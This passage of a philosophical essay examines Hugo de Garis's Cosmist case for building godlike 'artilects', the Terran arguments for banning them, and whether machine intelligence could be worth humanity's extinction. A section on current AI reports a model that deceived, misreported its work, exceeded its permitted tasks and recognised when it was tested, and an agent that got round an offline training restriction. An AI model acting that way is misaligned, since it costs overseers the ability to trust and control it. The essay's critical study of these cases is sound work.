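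De Garis had already suggested in the 2001 manuscript that some super-artilect might be experimenting with our universe. He remains a Cosmist in the essay, though its title might suggest that he gives up Cosmism for deism. His definition of Cosmism still includes the risk that artilects will wipe out humanity "as a pest".

The essay changes de Garis's emphasis more than his beliefs. Its main subject is the possible creator, and if the essay is right, people who build artilects may be continuing the process that produced their universe. That gives his religion a creation story, but it doesn't give anyone a duty to build artilects, because a creator who takes no interest in people has not asked them to build anything.

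The essay also contains an unintended argument for the Terrans. To show that no god looks after people, de Garis points to the 200 to 300 million killed for political reasons in the 20th century, many of whom presumably believed a god would protect them. If an artilect created the universe, it let those people die, and that is the only evidence he has of how an artilect treats humanity. The American Culture's *When men fabricate new gods, will those gods invent new universes?*, a short comment on the essay, raised a similar worry, that gods made by humans would probably ignore their makers' wishes.

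### Geraci's comparison with apocalyptic religion

Other writers on AI have also described their subject in religious terms. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci (2010) argued that a group of popular science books repeats the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. The main ones are by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Geraci counts de Garis's 2005 book among those that support them. Almost all these writers reject the God of the Bible but keep the promise of salvation.

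The table sets out the features that Geraci identifies and adds de Garis's version of each.

| Feature | Ancient apocalyptic belief | Moravec and Kurzweil | De Garis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies limit what minds can learn, and then they die | People are short-lived, stupid and stuck on Earth |
| What brings the change | God's plan | Evolution and ever faster technology | Technology, followed by a human decision and probably a war |
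| When it comes | Very soon | Soon | Probably late this century, after his own death |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | A virtual paradise, and a cosmos that thinks | A universe for artilects to explore |
| What happens to believers | They live for ever in angelic bodies | They live for ever as minds copied into machines | They may die with everyone else |

The first row is a close match. Geraci cites de Garis, among others, for the complaint that living things made of protein will never think as well or as long as machines, and for the call for a new religion. The second row is a looser match. Geraci reports that de Garis suggested in 2005 that the laws of physics themselves might lead to supremely intelligent machines, which resembles a divine plan. In the 2001 manuscript, though, de Garis calls the artilect only "probably" inevitable.

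De Garis is arguably closer to the ancient beliefs than Moravec or Kurzweil in that he expects a terrible final conflict. Moravec, by Geraci's account, expects people to live comfortably, as in the Garden of Eden, before they move into machines. But ancient believers could take comfort in knowing that God would win, whereas nobody knows who will win the artilect war, and de Garis doesn't think victory for his own side would guarantee anyone's safety.

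The last row shows the most serious mismatch. Geraci notes that Kevin Warwick and David Levy differ from the other authors on copying human minds into machines. Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains instead, and Levy is vague about what people will become. Geraci does not name de Garis as an exception. He has some reason not to, since de Garis thought scientists might be able to scan a brain into a computer within 20 to 50 years, and that many people would choose this to become immortal.

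But de Garis doubted that a person would survive becoming an artilect. In his chapter on the Cosmists, he starts from his own wish not to die. If he could make himself immortal, he would also like to be ten per cent more intelligent, so that he could appreciate string theory with less effort. He then sees no reason to stop at ten per cent, or a million times, or anything short of an asteroid-sized artilect. But he asks what "I" would mean then, since the original person would be a negligible part of a machine with 10⁴⁰ components, which would swamp and ignore him. If the change were quick, he says, his old self would in a sense have died. He concludes that he might as well build the artilect from scratch and think of it as his child.

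According to Geraci, Moravec and Kurzweil believe that a person is a pattern in the brain, so an exact copy of the pattern is still that person. De Garis could accept this and keep his objection, because he worries about what happens to the pattern after someone copies it and adds a trillion trillion times as much material. A defender of uploading might reply that adults also share very little with the babies they were. De Garis's point about speed partly answers this, since a baby grows up gradually and no stage overwhelms the last.

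So he considered the salvation that Geraci describes and argued himself out of it, though he kept some of the wish, and a little later he writes that it would be nice to be a god. A Cosmist need not expect to gain anything personally from the artilects, which makes Cosmism less selfish than a religion of uploading but also more alarming. Unlike a religious martyr, a Cosmist risks everyone's life, and he lacks the strong reason to make sure people survive that he would have if he were building a machine to live in.

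Geraci thinks these ideas come from these writers' religious surroundings, and compares them with ideas from Japan. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. In this tradition, a robot can share in the sacredness that people already find in trees, rivers and each other without having to surpass them. De Garis spent eight years in Japan, but his artilect remained a supreme being far above humanity. This fits Geraci's explanation but is weak evidence for it, because de Garis had worked out his main ideas before he moved there and, by his own account, hated the place.

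Geraci also says that the authors use themes of salvation to give their books cultural authority. De Garis probably didn't gain much authority this way. A literary agent had told him that an early draft was well written but "fantastical" and would be hard to sell, and talk of building gods is unlikely to have helped. He seems to have used religious language because it described what he felt. Geraci himself credits these authors with intellectual honesty for stating their spiritual claims openly.

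### How far he believed it

De Garis says he both wants artilects and is terrified of them, and a sceptic could doubt either claim. One reason to believe him is that he spent ten years presenting both sides without choosing. He stopped when friends called it hypocritical to demand that humanity choose while he refused to. Someone who only wanted attention would probably have picked a side much sooner. However, he was never quite neutral. When he asked in 1990 whether humanity had a duty to build artilects, he phrased the question as "Could one not argue", which invites the answer yes.

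He also kept building artificial brains until he retired, even though some people told him after his talks that he deserved to be killed if he continued. Ordinary ambition explains this persistence as well as Cosmism does. He wanted to be remembered as the father of the artificial brain, and he dreamed of multibillion-dollar national projects. He also believed that the machines of the next 30 to 40 years would be useful and not yet dangerous, so continuing his work didn't conflict with his fears.

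The evidence for de Garis's fear is mostly his own account. He describes lying awake in awe of what artilects could do, then waking hours later in a sweat from a nightmare in which they kill his descendants. He says the nightmare recurs and is horrible enough to wake him, although he is a heavy sleeper.

His family history makes his horror of mass killing easier to believe. The Nazis gassed his second wife's mother at Auschwitz. His wife, then five, survived because someone handed her to a stranger on a railway platform in Brussels, where the trains for the camps were waiting. He asks in the manuscript whether his work makes him a worse monster than Hitler or Stalin, which is an uncomfortable question to print about oneself but also the sort that journalists like to quote.

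He offers a better argument when he says that he can't be a complete Cosmist, because a complete Cosmist would work quietly and never mention the danger. He could have lost his research by speaking out, as one correspondent warned him. But his reply undermines the argument, because he was apparently willing to put his work ahead of warning the public. He said that he felt a moral duty to warn people, but also that he bent with the wind like a reed so that his work could continue. If public opinion became too hostile, he would "perhaps" tone the warnings down.

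In his opening chapter, de Garis writes, "So publicly I'm Terran", and soon afterwards, "Privately I'm Cosmist". By "publicly Terran" he means that he is raising the alarm, not that he tells the public he opposes artilects. The passage looks more suspicious than any other, but he put both statements in a manuscript that anyone could read, so he wasn't hiding his Cosmism. The more serious problem is that he wants the same book to warn people about the Cosmists and to win recruits for them. He could sincerely want both, but winning recruits would add to the danger he warns about.

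Another reason for caution is that he says his earlier campaign for men's liberation trained him to promote an ideology. In that campaign he called women who lived on their husbands' money "fluffies", the men who paid for them "robots", and financially independent women "FIPs". The media, he says, "lapped it up". He similarly invented Cosmists and Terrans as two opposed groups, with names that favour one of them. He admits that he describes the split between them in black and white "for dramatic effect", and that most people probably have some sympathy with both.

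None of this means he was pretending. He says he fights hard when he feels somebody has treated him unjustly, and he seems to have believed in men's liberation as firmly as he later believed in Cosmism. But readers should not treat the two camps as something he discovered, because he designed them to start an argument.

His interest in films is open to the same two readings. A successful film might have brought him money and fame, but anyone who truly thought that billions of lives were at stake would also have wanted one. In 2001 he thought a Hollywood blockbuster would be the most effective way to spread his message, and said that filmmakers in several countries had shown interest. *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012), which introduces an interview with him, reports that he was technical consultant to a major Hollywood film about species dominance, due in 2013. De Garis expected this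 film and Steven Spielberg's planned *Robopocalypse* to make the subject mainstream by 2014, but Spielberg put *Robopocalypse* on hold in early 2013.

De Garis never had to show whether he would accept the deaths that Cosmism might cause. He expected artilects to arrive after his own death, and more than once in the manuscript he consoles himself that he will probably die peacefully in bed. He expects the harm to fall on his grandchildren. When he asked himself whether he would go on if billions of deaths were certain, he could leave the question open because nothing he was doing required an answer.

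De Garis was still predicting the artilect war in the 2012 interview, when he no longer had a laboratory to advertise. That counts against the suspicion that he used the idea mainly to attract funding. But he had written in 2001 that he devoted his life to Cosmism and hoped to spend his retirement advising younger brain builders, whereas Danaylov describes a retirement spent largely studying advanced mathematics and mathematical physics and teaching them in free home-made videos. Cosmism had also become one of several causes. He was promoting "Globism", his name for the campaign for a democratic world government, and had written a book about it.

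His basic position seems not to have changed after he declared himself a Cosmist. His definition of Cosmism included the risk of extinction in both 2001 and 2011, and the essay on deism speculated about the origin of the universe without changing what he wanted people to build. In February 2015 he was due to appear on the radio show of Alex Jones, an American broadcaster known for conspiracy theories. *Will a small tech elite pit themselves against the rest of humanity* (2015), the announcement for the show, said the discussion would cover whether artilects and the artilect war were inevitable, and the ethical responsibilities of scientists and engineers. Its title describes the conflict as a Terran would, as a few technologists against everybody else.

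## The Terran and Cyborg cases against the Cosmists

The Terrans object that a small group would risk everyone's life for a dream that most people don't share. In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis gives the Terrans a chapter, says that part of him agrees with them, and tries to argue as passionately for their side as for his own. In the 2008 paper, he cuts the chapter to about a page and adds an argument about timing that turns a case for banning artilects into a case for killing the people who would build them.

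### Why the Terrans want a ban

Terrans argue first that nobody can know in advance how an artilect would behave. De Garis compares people with mosquitoes, which people swat without a thought even though no 20th-century engineer could have built anything as intricate. An artilect might treat people the same way, for reasons they couldn't understand or for no reason at all. It might instead respect them as its parents.

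De Garis expects the Cosmists to reply by discussing how small the risk of extinction would have to be before it was acceptable. The Terrans would find this discussion horrifying, and futile because nobody could calculate the risk. The Cosmists therefore can't show that the risk is small, even though it might be. But the people who want to build a godlike machine should have to prove that it is safe, because nobody could undo extinction.

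The Terrans go on to demand a risk of exactly zero, which is more than their argument needs. People impose small risks on each other all the time. Someone who lives near an airport may die in a crash without having flown, but they probably benefit from air travel in some way, and a crash would kill a limited number of people. The Cosmists have less justification for the risk they impose. De Garis says that an artilect might discover how to cure cancer or run an economy without slumps, but it could use these discoveries to bargain for access to machines it wanted, so people could not count on benefiting. The harm could also extend to everyone alive, including those who voted against the project. A Terran can therefore accept ordinary risks and still refuse this one. De Garis calls this complaint "Cosmist inconsideration", and it is the best argument he gives the Terrans.

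Their technical argument comes from de Garis's own laboratory work. He thought engineers would have to evolve anything as complicated as a brain. With enough patience, an engineer could work out how one evolved module behaves, but this would be little help in designing another module or predicting what thousands of them would do together. An artilect would also keep evolving at electronic speed, so even the artilect might not understand its own behaviour.

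The Cosmists could answer that factories will test each machine before selling it. De Garis admits that nobody could test everything a massively complex brain might do. The Terrans add that testing a machine of human intelligence would be dangerous, because it might improve itself so fast that the testers lost control of it. De Garis thinks the Cosmists would find this argument very difficult to refute.

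The argument from "fear of difference" is much weaker. De Garis thinks that people evolved to fear unfamiliar things because a strange animal in the cave was often dangerous. As household robots approach human intelligence, he expects billions of people to feel this fear. The Terrans will say it hardly matters whether the fear is justified, since it makes people's lives worse and a ban would end it. That reasoning justifies far too much, because it would also support making somebody move away when their neighbours are frightened of them. De Garis himself suggests that the same instinct may play a role in racism.

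Fear of difference is more useful for predicting how people will react. De Garis expects most parents to use genetic engineering cautiously. They might protect a child from inherited diseases or make it a little taller, but few would want a child with an IQ of 220 who found them boring. If he is right, most parents will also refuse to turn their children into machines, and the Terrans will have many supporters who have never thought about extinction.

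### Why moving into deep space doesn't solve the problem

De Garis suggested in 1990 that the Cosmists might build their artilects on a distant planet and live with the consequences. In the manuscript, he has the Terrans reject this offer. They say their "fears will not be reduced with distance" because the artilects could kill the colonists and then come to Earth.

Distance offers less protection from an artilect than from a nuclear test. Governments tested nuclear weapons in deserts because an accident would stay where it happened, but an artilect could go anywhere, which is partly why the Cosmists admire it. The colonists can accept the risk for themselves but not for people on Earth, who would have no more say than if the laboratory were next door.

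A Cosmist could reply that if other civilisations have already built countless artilects, as de Garis thinks almost certain, a few more would add little to the danger to the Earth. However, any existing artilects have apparently left the Earth alone for a very long time, whereas ones built by humans would know where their makers came from.

In the speech that de Garis writes for them, the Terrans promise to spy on every colony, however distant, and to destroy with nuclear weapons any that declares independence. They would have to keep up this policing for as long as anyone could leave the Earth. A Terran who accepted a very small risk could settle for less, such as inspectors in each colony, but one who insisted on zero risk would always have reason to police more.

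### Whether the Terrans may strike first

De Garis bases the case for killing Cosmists on self-defence. If a burglar starts killing your family and you shoot him, a jury will sympathise. If a foreign dictator starts killing a country's citizens, its leader may decide to kill a few thousand of the dictator's soldiers now to prevent a larger war later. De Garis also mentions that the Soviet army had about 100,000 soldiers killed or injured for each major city on its way to Berlin, losses Stalin considered worthwhile to defeat the Nazis. The Terrans would likewise think it reasonable to kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of people.

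In the 2008 paper, de Garis explains that the Terrans would act early because artilects or advanced Cyborgs, once they exist, will easily win any fight against people. The Terrans therefore have to kill the Cosmists and Cyborgs while they still can. In the manuscript, he gives the Terrans at least an even chance against human Cosmists and no chance against artilects. If the Terrans wait for proof that the machines are dangerous, they could be too late to stop them.

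A simple count of lives seems to support the Terrans. A purge that killed four million out of eight billion people would kill one person in 2,000. On average, it would save more lives than it took if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.05 percentage points. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept an even smaller reduction.

But this calculation compares the purge with doing nothing. The Terrans could instead ban artilects, inspect laboratories, confiscate equipment and arrest people who broke the law. To justify a purge, they would have to show that it would reduce the risk much more than those measures would.

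The examples of self-defence don't justify killing Cosmists, because the burglar, the dictator and the Nazis had all started killing. A Cosmist who hasn't built anything hasn't attacked anyone, and most Cosmists never would build anything, since de Garis defines them by what they favour. When he asked his audiences to vote, they usually split about evenly between Cosmists and Terrans. If the public were similarly divided, killing everyone with Cosmist opinions would mean killing billions of people.

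A Terran might say that gentler enforcement is bound to fail, since de Garis imagines a time when one person could build an artilect in a basement with molecular tools. He thinks even democracies would need something like a police state to stop it. A purge would have the same difficulty, because if the police can't find a secret builder, soldiers can't either. De Garis also expects later generations to revive the Cosmist dream after any defeat, so a purge would probably only delay the building of artilects. It would also kill far more than a few million people, because he expects the Cosmists to see the strike coming and arm themselves. Even Cosmists who would have obeyed a ban have a reason to arm if the Terrans plan to kill them anyway.

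Self-defence could justify killing in a much narrower case. If a few people were about to switch on a machine that would very probably kill everyone, and the police had no other way to stop them, shooting them would be like shooting someone about to set off a bomb. But the police would need good evidence that the machine was that dangerous, and the Terrans' main argument is that nobody can know what an artilect will do. This uncertainty supports a ban, which a later government can lift if the fear proves mistaken, but it counts against killing because nobody can reverse a death. De Garis's Terrans also threaten to execute people who break the ban, but self-defence can't justify that, because a prisoner can't build an artilect.

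### The Cyborgs' proposal

The Cyborgs would rather experience an artilect's intelligence themselves than watch machines acquire it. Some of them also think that becoming artilects would prevent the war. If everyone moved in small steps from human to Cyborg to artilect, there would be no inferior species left for the artilects to exterminate and no Terrans to object. A member of de Garis's audience in Melbourne suggested a gentler version, in which intelligent machines might gradually join human life until people found that having a human body was not very important to being human.

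De Garis calls the proposal naive because it could only work if everybody changed at the same speed. Rich countries could afford the technology sooner than poor ones, and millions of people would refuse it. People who stayed human would have to live among Cyborgs they couldn't recognise, since an implant of a few cubic millimetres would be invisible from outside. In the 2008 paper, he expects the growing number of Cyborgs in daily life to hasten the Terrans' first strike.

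This is a good reply, because the proposal removes the conflict only if everyone joins, and anyone who refuses is still in danger from far more powerful beings. But the Cyborgs don't need everyone to change at the same speed. People already live alongside others who are much richer or better armed, and they need a good reason to expect decent treatment. A Cyborg who began life as somebody's daughter gives them more reason than a machine that evolved from random circuits, provided that enough of the daughter remains.

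De Garis imagines a young mother who adds computing matter the size of a grain of sugar to her newborn baby's brain. The grain can do trillions of times as much processing as the brain, so the baby will use only about a trillionth of its mental capacity for human thoughts. He says the mother has in effect killed her baby and now has an "artilect in human disguise".

In a later chapter he calculates that a cubic millimetre of such matter would have billions of trillions of times the brain's capacity, about a billion times more than the example needs. But both figures are bit rates, which don't measure whose thoughts are in control. If the grain only stored memories and did sums when the child wanted them, she could still be a child, with an extraordinary memory, even if it performed nearly all the operations in her head. De Garis assumes that the grain would have thoughts of its own, in which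 case the mother really would have put a stranger inside her child. He expects an artilect inside a human brain to become frustrated with its body and want to leave it.

The example also makes the Cyborgs' case look worse by using a baby, who can't consent, and a change made all at once. An adult could add machine parts a little at a time. De Garis accepts that early on, the human and machine parts might contribute about equally to what a Cyborg can do. He also admits that he finds the Cyborg scenario "harder to judge" than most of the other ways to avoid a catastrophe.

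A Cyborg who keeps adding parts will eventually become an artilect and pose all the risks to everyone else that the Terrans object to. One who stops early is only an improved human, and humanity still has to decide whether to build artilects.

### Whether the choice is binary

De Garis calls the decision binary because humanity must either build artilects and accept the risk or not build them. The choice is binary only because he defines an artilect as a machine of godlike intelligence and believes that nobody could control one. People can also choose how capable to make their machines, what to make them value, and how long to wait. On timing, de Garis himself proposes continuing research until machines threaten to become much smarter than people, then deciding whether to go on.

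The most obvious alternative is a lasting cap on machine intelligence. De Garis himself expects that, after a series of accidents, the United Nations will try to ban machines above a "humanly safe" level. One correspondent asked him why people couldn't stop just short of the artilect and keep making powerful tools they can control. De Garis replied by citing the religious appeal of building gods, which doesn't answer the question for people who don't feel that appeal.

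Elsewhere he objects, more convincingly, that countries would not keep to a cap. Japan, for example, might refuse to stop if Korea or China went on building and took its customers. This problem is serious, but it applies equally to the Terran ban, because a ban on artilects is a cap on machine intelligence. If no cap could last, humanity could not choose the Terran option either, and de Garis would have no reason to ask people to vote.

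A cap would also be hard to define. De Garis writes about a robot's "artificial intelligence quotient" without explaining how anyone would measure it. Regulators could limit something easier to measure, such as the amount of computing used to build a machine, but they would have to lower the limit whenever engineers learned to build equally capable machines with less computing. They would also have to set it well below the danger point, since a machine might improve itself suddenly. Still, a Cosmist could find a cap easier to accept than a permanent ban, because a later generation that understood such machines better could raise it.

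Another possibility is to build machines that value people. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001), in *Götterdämmerung*, compared the coming of superintelligent machines to Wagner's opera, in which the god Wotan creates free human beings and the gods then perish. He asked whether people's creation would destroy them too. Both he and de Garis expected the machine to become a new god, but only Hibbard thought people would have an intimate relationship with it.

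Hibbard wrote that people would understand such a machine about as well as pets understand their owners. Pets can still live well, because their owners are usually fond of them. In his work of those years, Hibbard proposed giving machines a similar fondness. They would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces and voices, and making people happy would then become their basic drive. But a machine might learn to produce only the signs of happiness, for instance by making people smile all the time. Hibbard's plan would therefore not remove the risk, but it might make it much smaller, which matters to anyone willing to accept some risk.

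De Garis rejected a similar suggestion from a correspondent who wanted to put "respect for humanity" into the most basic software of the first artilects, so that later ones would inherit it. He compared it to the laws that science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots to stop them from harming people, which de Garis had thought naive when he first read about them as a teenager. He argued that an artilect could remove any rule it didn't like. This is a good objection to a rule that the artilect wants to escape, but not to a value it really holds, just as someone who loves their children would not take a pill to stop loving them, even if it made life easier.

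His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that artilects have to keep evolving to become more intelligent, and random mutations would alter whatever circuits made them safe. Engineers could not protect those circuits because they would not know how the circuits worked. If he is right, engineers could not reliably give a machine good values or be sure it would keep them.

### How far his objection applies to today's AI

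Engineers no longer have to rely on random mutation, and they have much more control than de Garis had. To train a large neural network, they show it an example, measure its error, and calculate whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the error. They repeat this a huge number of times, then train the network further by rewarding behaviour they want, which can include following instructions and telling the truth. They usually fix the weights before release, so the network's circuits don't change in each customer's home as those of de Garis's household robots would.

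However, training adjusts a network according to what it does, just as selection did in de Garis's experiments. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and researchers can explain only some of what happens inside the network. Engineers therefore still depend heavily on tests to find out how a new model will behave, much as de Garis did with his modules.

OpenAI's decision to cancel a release of a new model illustrates both the problem and a way of managing it. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company, which makes ChatGPT, had cancelled the model's planned October release after internal tests. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

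Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had made progress against "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, but had to balance persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had not intended to make the model disobedient, and de Garis would recognise the problem of rewarding a machine for one thing and getting something else as well. Unlike the Terrans in his manuscript, OpenAI could test the model safely enough to discover its faults, and it held the model back.

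The Terrans' fear that the tests themselves could be dangerous also has some support. Mint describes an earlier incident, on 20 September 2026, involving a different OpenAI model. An agent that was supposed to work offline during training got round the restriction and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. The incident was far less serious than an artilect escaping from its factory, but a much more capable machine could do a great deal in that time.

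Developers can correct some of these faults. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that another of its new models was more likely than its predecessor to stay within its task and to be honest about its limitations. (The name Terra is unrelated to de Garis's Terrans.) Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2, a newer Astra model, nearly two months after cancelling GPT-6.1. Before that, it had resumed training its most capable systems without internet access.

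In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report, which rated GPT-6.2 Astra about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaved as intended. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. That may be too pessimistic, since a model can recognise a test and still behave the same way outside it. But the more often models recognise tests, the less developers can infer from a good score about how they will behave elsewhere.

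De Garis was therefore wrong to treat evolutionary engineering as the only way to build such machines, but right that engineers would have trouble predicting what they had built. His stronger claim, that nobody could ever make an artilect safe, needs more evidence than the faults of 2026 models. Developers can still test and retrain these models and decide not to release them. A Terran would answer that an artilect might prevent developers from doing any of this.

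## Whether an artilect could be worth the risk of extinction

If engineers can't show that an artilect would be safe, a Cosmist has to argue that it would be worth the danger. De Garis hoped philosophers would take up this question. In his February 2001 essay, he said he was trying to persuade Peter Singer, a prominent ethicist at Princeton, to write a book on "artilect ethics". In the 2008 paper, de Garis complained that most philosophers were still unaware of the issue and needed educating.

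He never set out his own claim about value step by step, but his texts contain the parts of an argument:

1. Human beings are insignificant on the scale of the universe.
2. An artilect would be significant on that scale, because it could live for billions of years and would understand and do far more than people can.
3. An artilect's worth is proportional to its capacity, so one artilect is worth at least a trillion trillion people.
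4. People should choose whatever has the highest expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its chance and adding up the results.
5. Those who want to build an artilect may expose everyone else to the risk.

If all five are true, the Cosmists may build artilects, and should, even if humanity dies out as a result.

Two of these premises are hard to reconcile. In the manuscript, de Garis writes that people are "of zero significance on the cosmic scale". If he means that they have no value, his comparison between people and artilects fails, because a trillion trillion times zero is still zero. A Cosmist has to say that each person is worth something and that an artilect is worth enormously more. But if an artilect is worth a trillion trillion times as much as a person, it outweighs humanity however much each person matters, so the argument doesn't need people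 to be insignificant. The references to stars and galaxies mainly make extinction feel like a smaller loss.

### Whether a vast universe makes people unimportant

Many people have felt that the size of the universe makes their lives pointless. In *The Absurd*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1971) took the feeling seriously but found no good argument for it. If a life of seventy years is absurd, he asked, wouldn't an eternal one be infinitely absurd? And why would human lives be any less absurd if people were big enough to fill the universe? Nagel was writing about people, but his questions also apply to an artilect, which de Garis recommends building partly because it would be huge and immortal.

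An artilect would be tiny by cosmic standards. According to the manuscript, an asteroid-sized one would have 10⁴⁰ atoms. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰, so the machine would make up one part in 10⁴⁰ of it. Like a person, it would be invisible in a photograph of a galaxy. If size makes people trivial, it makes the artilect trivial too. De Garis is right that the universe "wouldn't give a damn" about human extinction, but it would be just as indifferent to artilects.

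Nagel thought the feeling that life is absurd comes from people's ability to step back from their lives and notice that their reasons for caring about anything rest on habits and responses they can't justify without going in a circle. One way to picture this is to imagine a "nebula's-eye view". A mouse works hard to stay alive, but its life isn't absurd, because it can't see that it is only a mouse. An artilect that constantly examined and rebuilt itself, as de Garis expects, would presumably be better at stepping back than any person. Even after studying physics for a billion years, it could still question whether physics was worth the time. Nagel didn't consider absurdity a disaster and recommended living with some irony, but his account gives artilects no advantage over people.

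A Cosmist might reply that people can give their lives significance by serving as the stepping stone to a higher form of being. But Nagel argued that if people learned another species had bred them for food, their part in that larger scheme wouldn't give their lives meaning, partly because they wouldn't know whether the other creatures' lives mattered. A larger purpose helps only if people can understand why it is important. De Garis says they can't in this case, comparing a person judging an artilect's achievements to a mouse studying general relativity. He could appeal instead to achievements people do understand, such as discovering new laws of physics, but then he would be relying on ordinary human standards rather than a cosmic point of view.

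Some philosophers, including Bernard Williams, have thought that there is no cosmic point of view, in which case de Garis's phrase "cosmic tragedy" would be confused. But in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, Guy Kahane (2013) sees nothing confused in taking the cosmic point of view, which he says only means considering everything of value, everywhere, at once. Kahane's view helps de Garis by allowing him to ask how much humanity matters overall.

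Kahane's reasoning doesn't help de Garis. Kahane separates a thing's value from its significance. Value doesn't depend on surroundings, so pain is equally bad in a small universe and an infinite one. Significance is how much attention something deserves given what else of value there is. A stain on your suit deserves some attention on an ordinary day, but none while you are watching a terrible accident. Empty space contains nothing of value, so people deserve no less attention however much of it surrounds them.

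Humanity's significance depends on who else exists. Kahane argues that if people are alone in the universe, they may be the most important thing in it, and their extinction might end everything of value there. If there are many other civilisations, humanity matters much less. De Garis thinks there are "zillions" of artilect civilisations. This gives him a real argument for human insignificance, separate from his argument about the number of stars. But by the same reasoning, a new artilect from Earth would be insignificant too.

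A Cosmist could say that the new artilect's value in itself would not depend on how many others there were. By Kahane's reasoning that is correct, but the same is true of every human life. The Cosmist can measure by value or by significance, but has to use the same measure for people and machines.

Kahane does think a perfect supreme being would make people insignificant, because anyone's value would be negligible beside God's. Believers often say the opposite, that God gives human life its importance. If an artilect were such a being, building it would make people insignificant. But Kahane has perfect goodness in mind, and de Garis claims only that an artilect would be extremely powerful and intelligent. Even beside a perfect being, people's pain would be just as bad as before.

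### From capacity to worth

De Garis therefore has to base an artilect's worth on what it could do. In the manuscript, he attributes to the Cosmists the view that one artilect is "worth" a trillion trillion (10²⁴) human beings. In the essay, he raises the figure to a trillion trillion trillion (10³⁶) and speaks for himself. He puts "worth" in quotation marks both times and doesn't explain either number.

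These figures probably come from his hardware estimates, though this is an inference. In the 2008 paper, 10²⁴ is the ratio between the bit rate of a hand-held artilect and that of a brain. The manuscript's first chapter also gives 10²⁴ as the number of atoms in an apple, and the essay gives 10³⁶ as the number in an asteroid. The essay's bit-rate ratio is 10³⁹, which matches neither figure. He may only have wanted a very large number, but he seems to have reused an estimate of how much a machine can store or process as a measure of how much the machine matters.

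This rule for measuring worth gives absurd results. Supercomputers already have at least a hundred times the bit rate de Garis gives for the brain, and nobody thinks that switching one off is as bad as killing a hundred people. Under this rule, an African elephant would also be worth more than a person, because it has about three times as many neurons, and a toddler would be worth more than an adult, because young children have more connections between their neurons.

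For an artilect to be worth the risk of extinction for its own sake, it would have to be conscious, because a machine that felt nothing could be useful or impressive but couldn't be better or worse off. De Garis's point that people are conscious and made of ordinary matter shows at most that some machine could be conscious. The artilect's life would also have to go well for it. De Garis describes its knowledge, powers and immortality, but hardly mentions whether it would enjoy its existence. Finally, it would have to get vastly more out of life than a person does, and it would have to make sense to add up the value of people's lives and compare the total with the value of the artilect's.

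In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick had already imagined a being like this, a "utility monster" that gains far more happiness from whatever people give up than they lose by giving it up. Utilitarians believe that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being, so they would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to the monster. Nozick thought this conclusion was unacceptable and counted it against utilitarianism, but de Garis accepts nearly the same conclusion about artilects.

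De Garis imagines an artilect that encloses the Sun and absorbs all its light. Leaving the Earth its usual sunlight would keep ten billion people alive and reduce the artilect's power by about one part in two billion. But suppose the artilect is worth 10²⁴ people and its worth is proportional to its power. Then that fraction of its power is worth about 450 trillion people, far more than the ten billion who need the sunlight, so the artilect ought to take that sunlight too.

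In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that people might build utility monsters as conscious computer programs. They call such a being a "super-beneficiary", which the reference page *Super-beneficiaries* defines as a being "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". A digital mind might run millions of times faster than a brain, and so experience centuries of happiness in an hour.

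Shulman and Bostrom also warn that rejecting utilitarianism doesn't avoid the problem. Even if nobody violated anyone's rights, such minds could have stronger moral claims than people to public help or scarce resources, and people could then justifiably claim less. A Cosmist can therefore cite them for the idea that a machine's interests might outweigh a person's. But these arguments are about well-being, so a machine that discovered every law of physics but felt nothing wouldn't be a super-beneficiary.

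It is also unclear whose well-being this would be. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate one mind that outweighs people with many minds that outweigh them collectively. De Garis blurs the same distinction when he writes that an artilect could be "living the lives" of zillions of people every second. An artilect could do as much processing as all those brains without living all those lives. If it did contain those lives, the value would belong to an enormous population, and the Cosmists could aim for that population without making any member of it a god.

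Even a happy super-beneficiary might not justify taking risks. According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, whether people should create such minds depends on whether adding happy lives to the world is good in itself. If it is, they probably should. If it isn't, the answer depends partly on whether the new minds would benefit those who already exist. Anyone who thinks adding happy lives isn't good in itself has no reason to be a Cosmist, since de Garis doesn't argue that artilects would benefit people.

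The best defence of de Garis's valuation starts from most people's belief that a person's life is worth more than a mouse's because of what people can do, such as understand the world, make plans and love each other. Kahane relies on a similar judgement when he gives people a special importance among the animals. If these abilities make a life more valuable, it would be a strange coincidence if value stopped rising at exactly the human level. A being as far above people in these abilities as people are above mice would then matter far more than a person. People couldn't see why, but that would be no more evidence against the being's greater value than a mouse's ignorance is against a person's.

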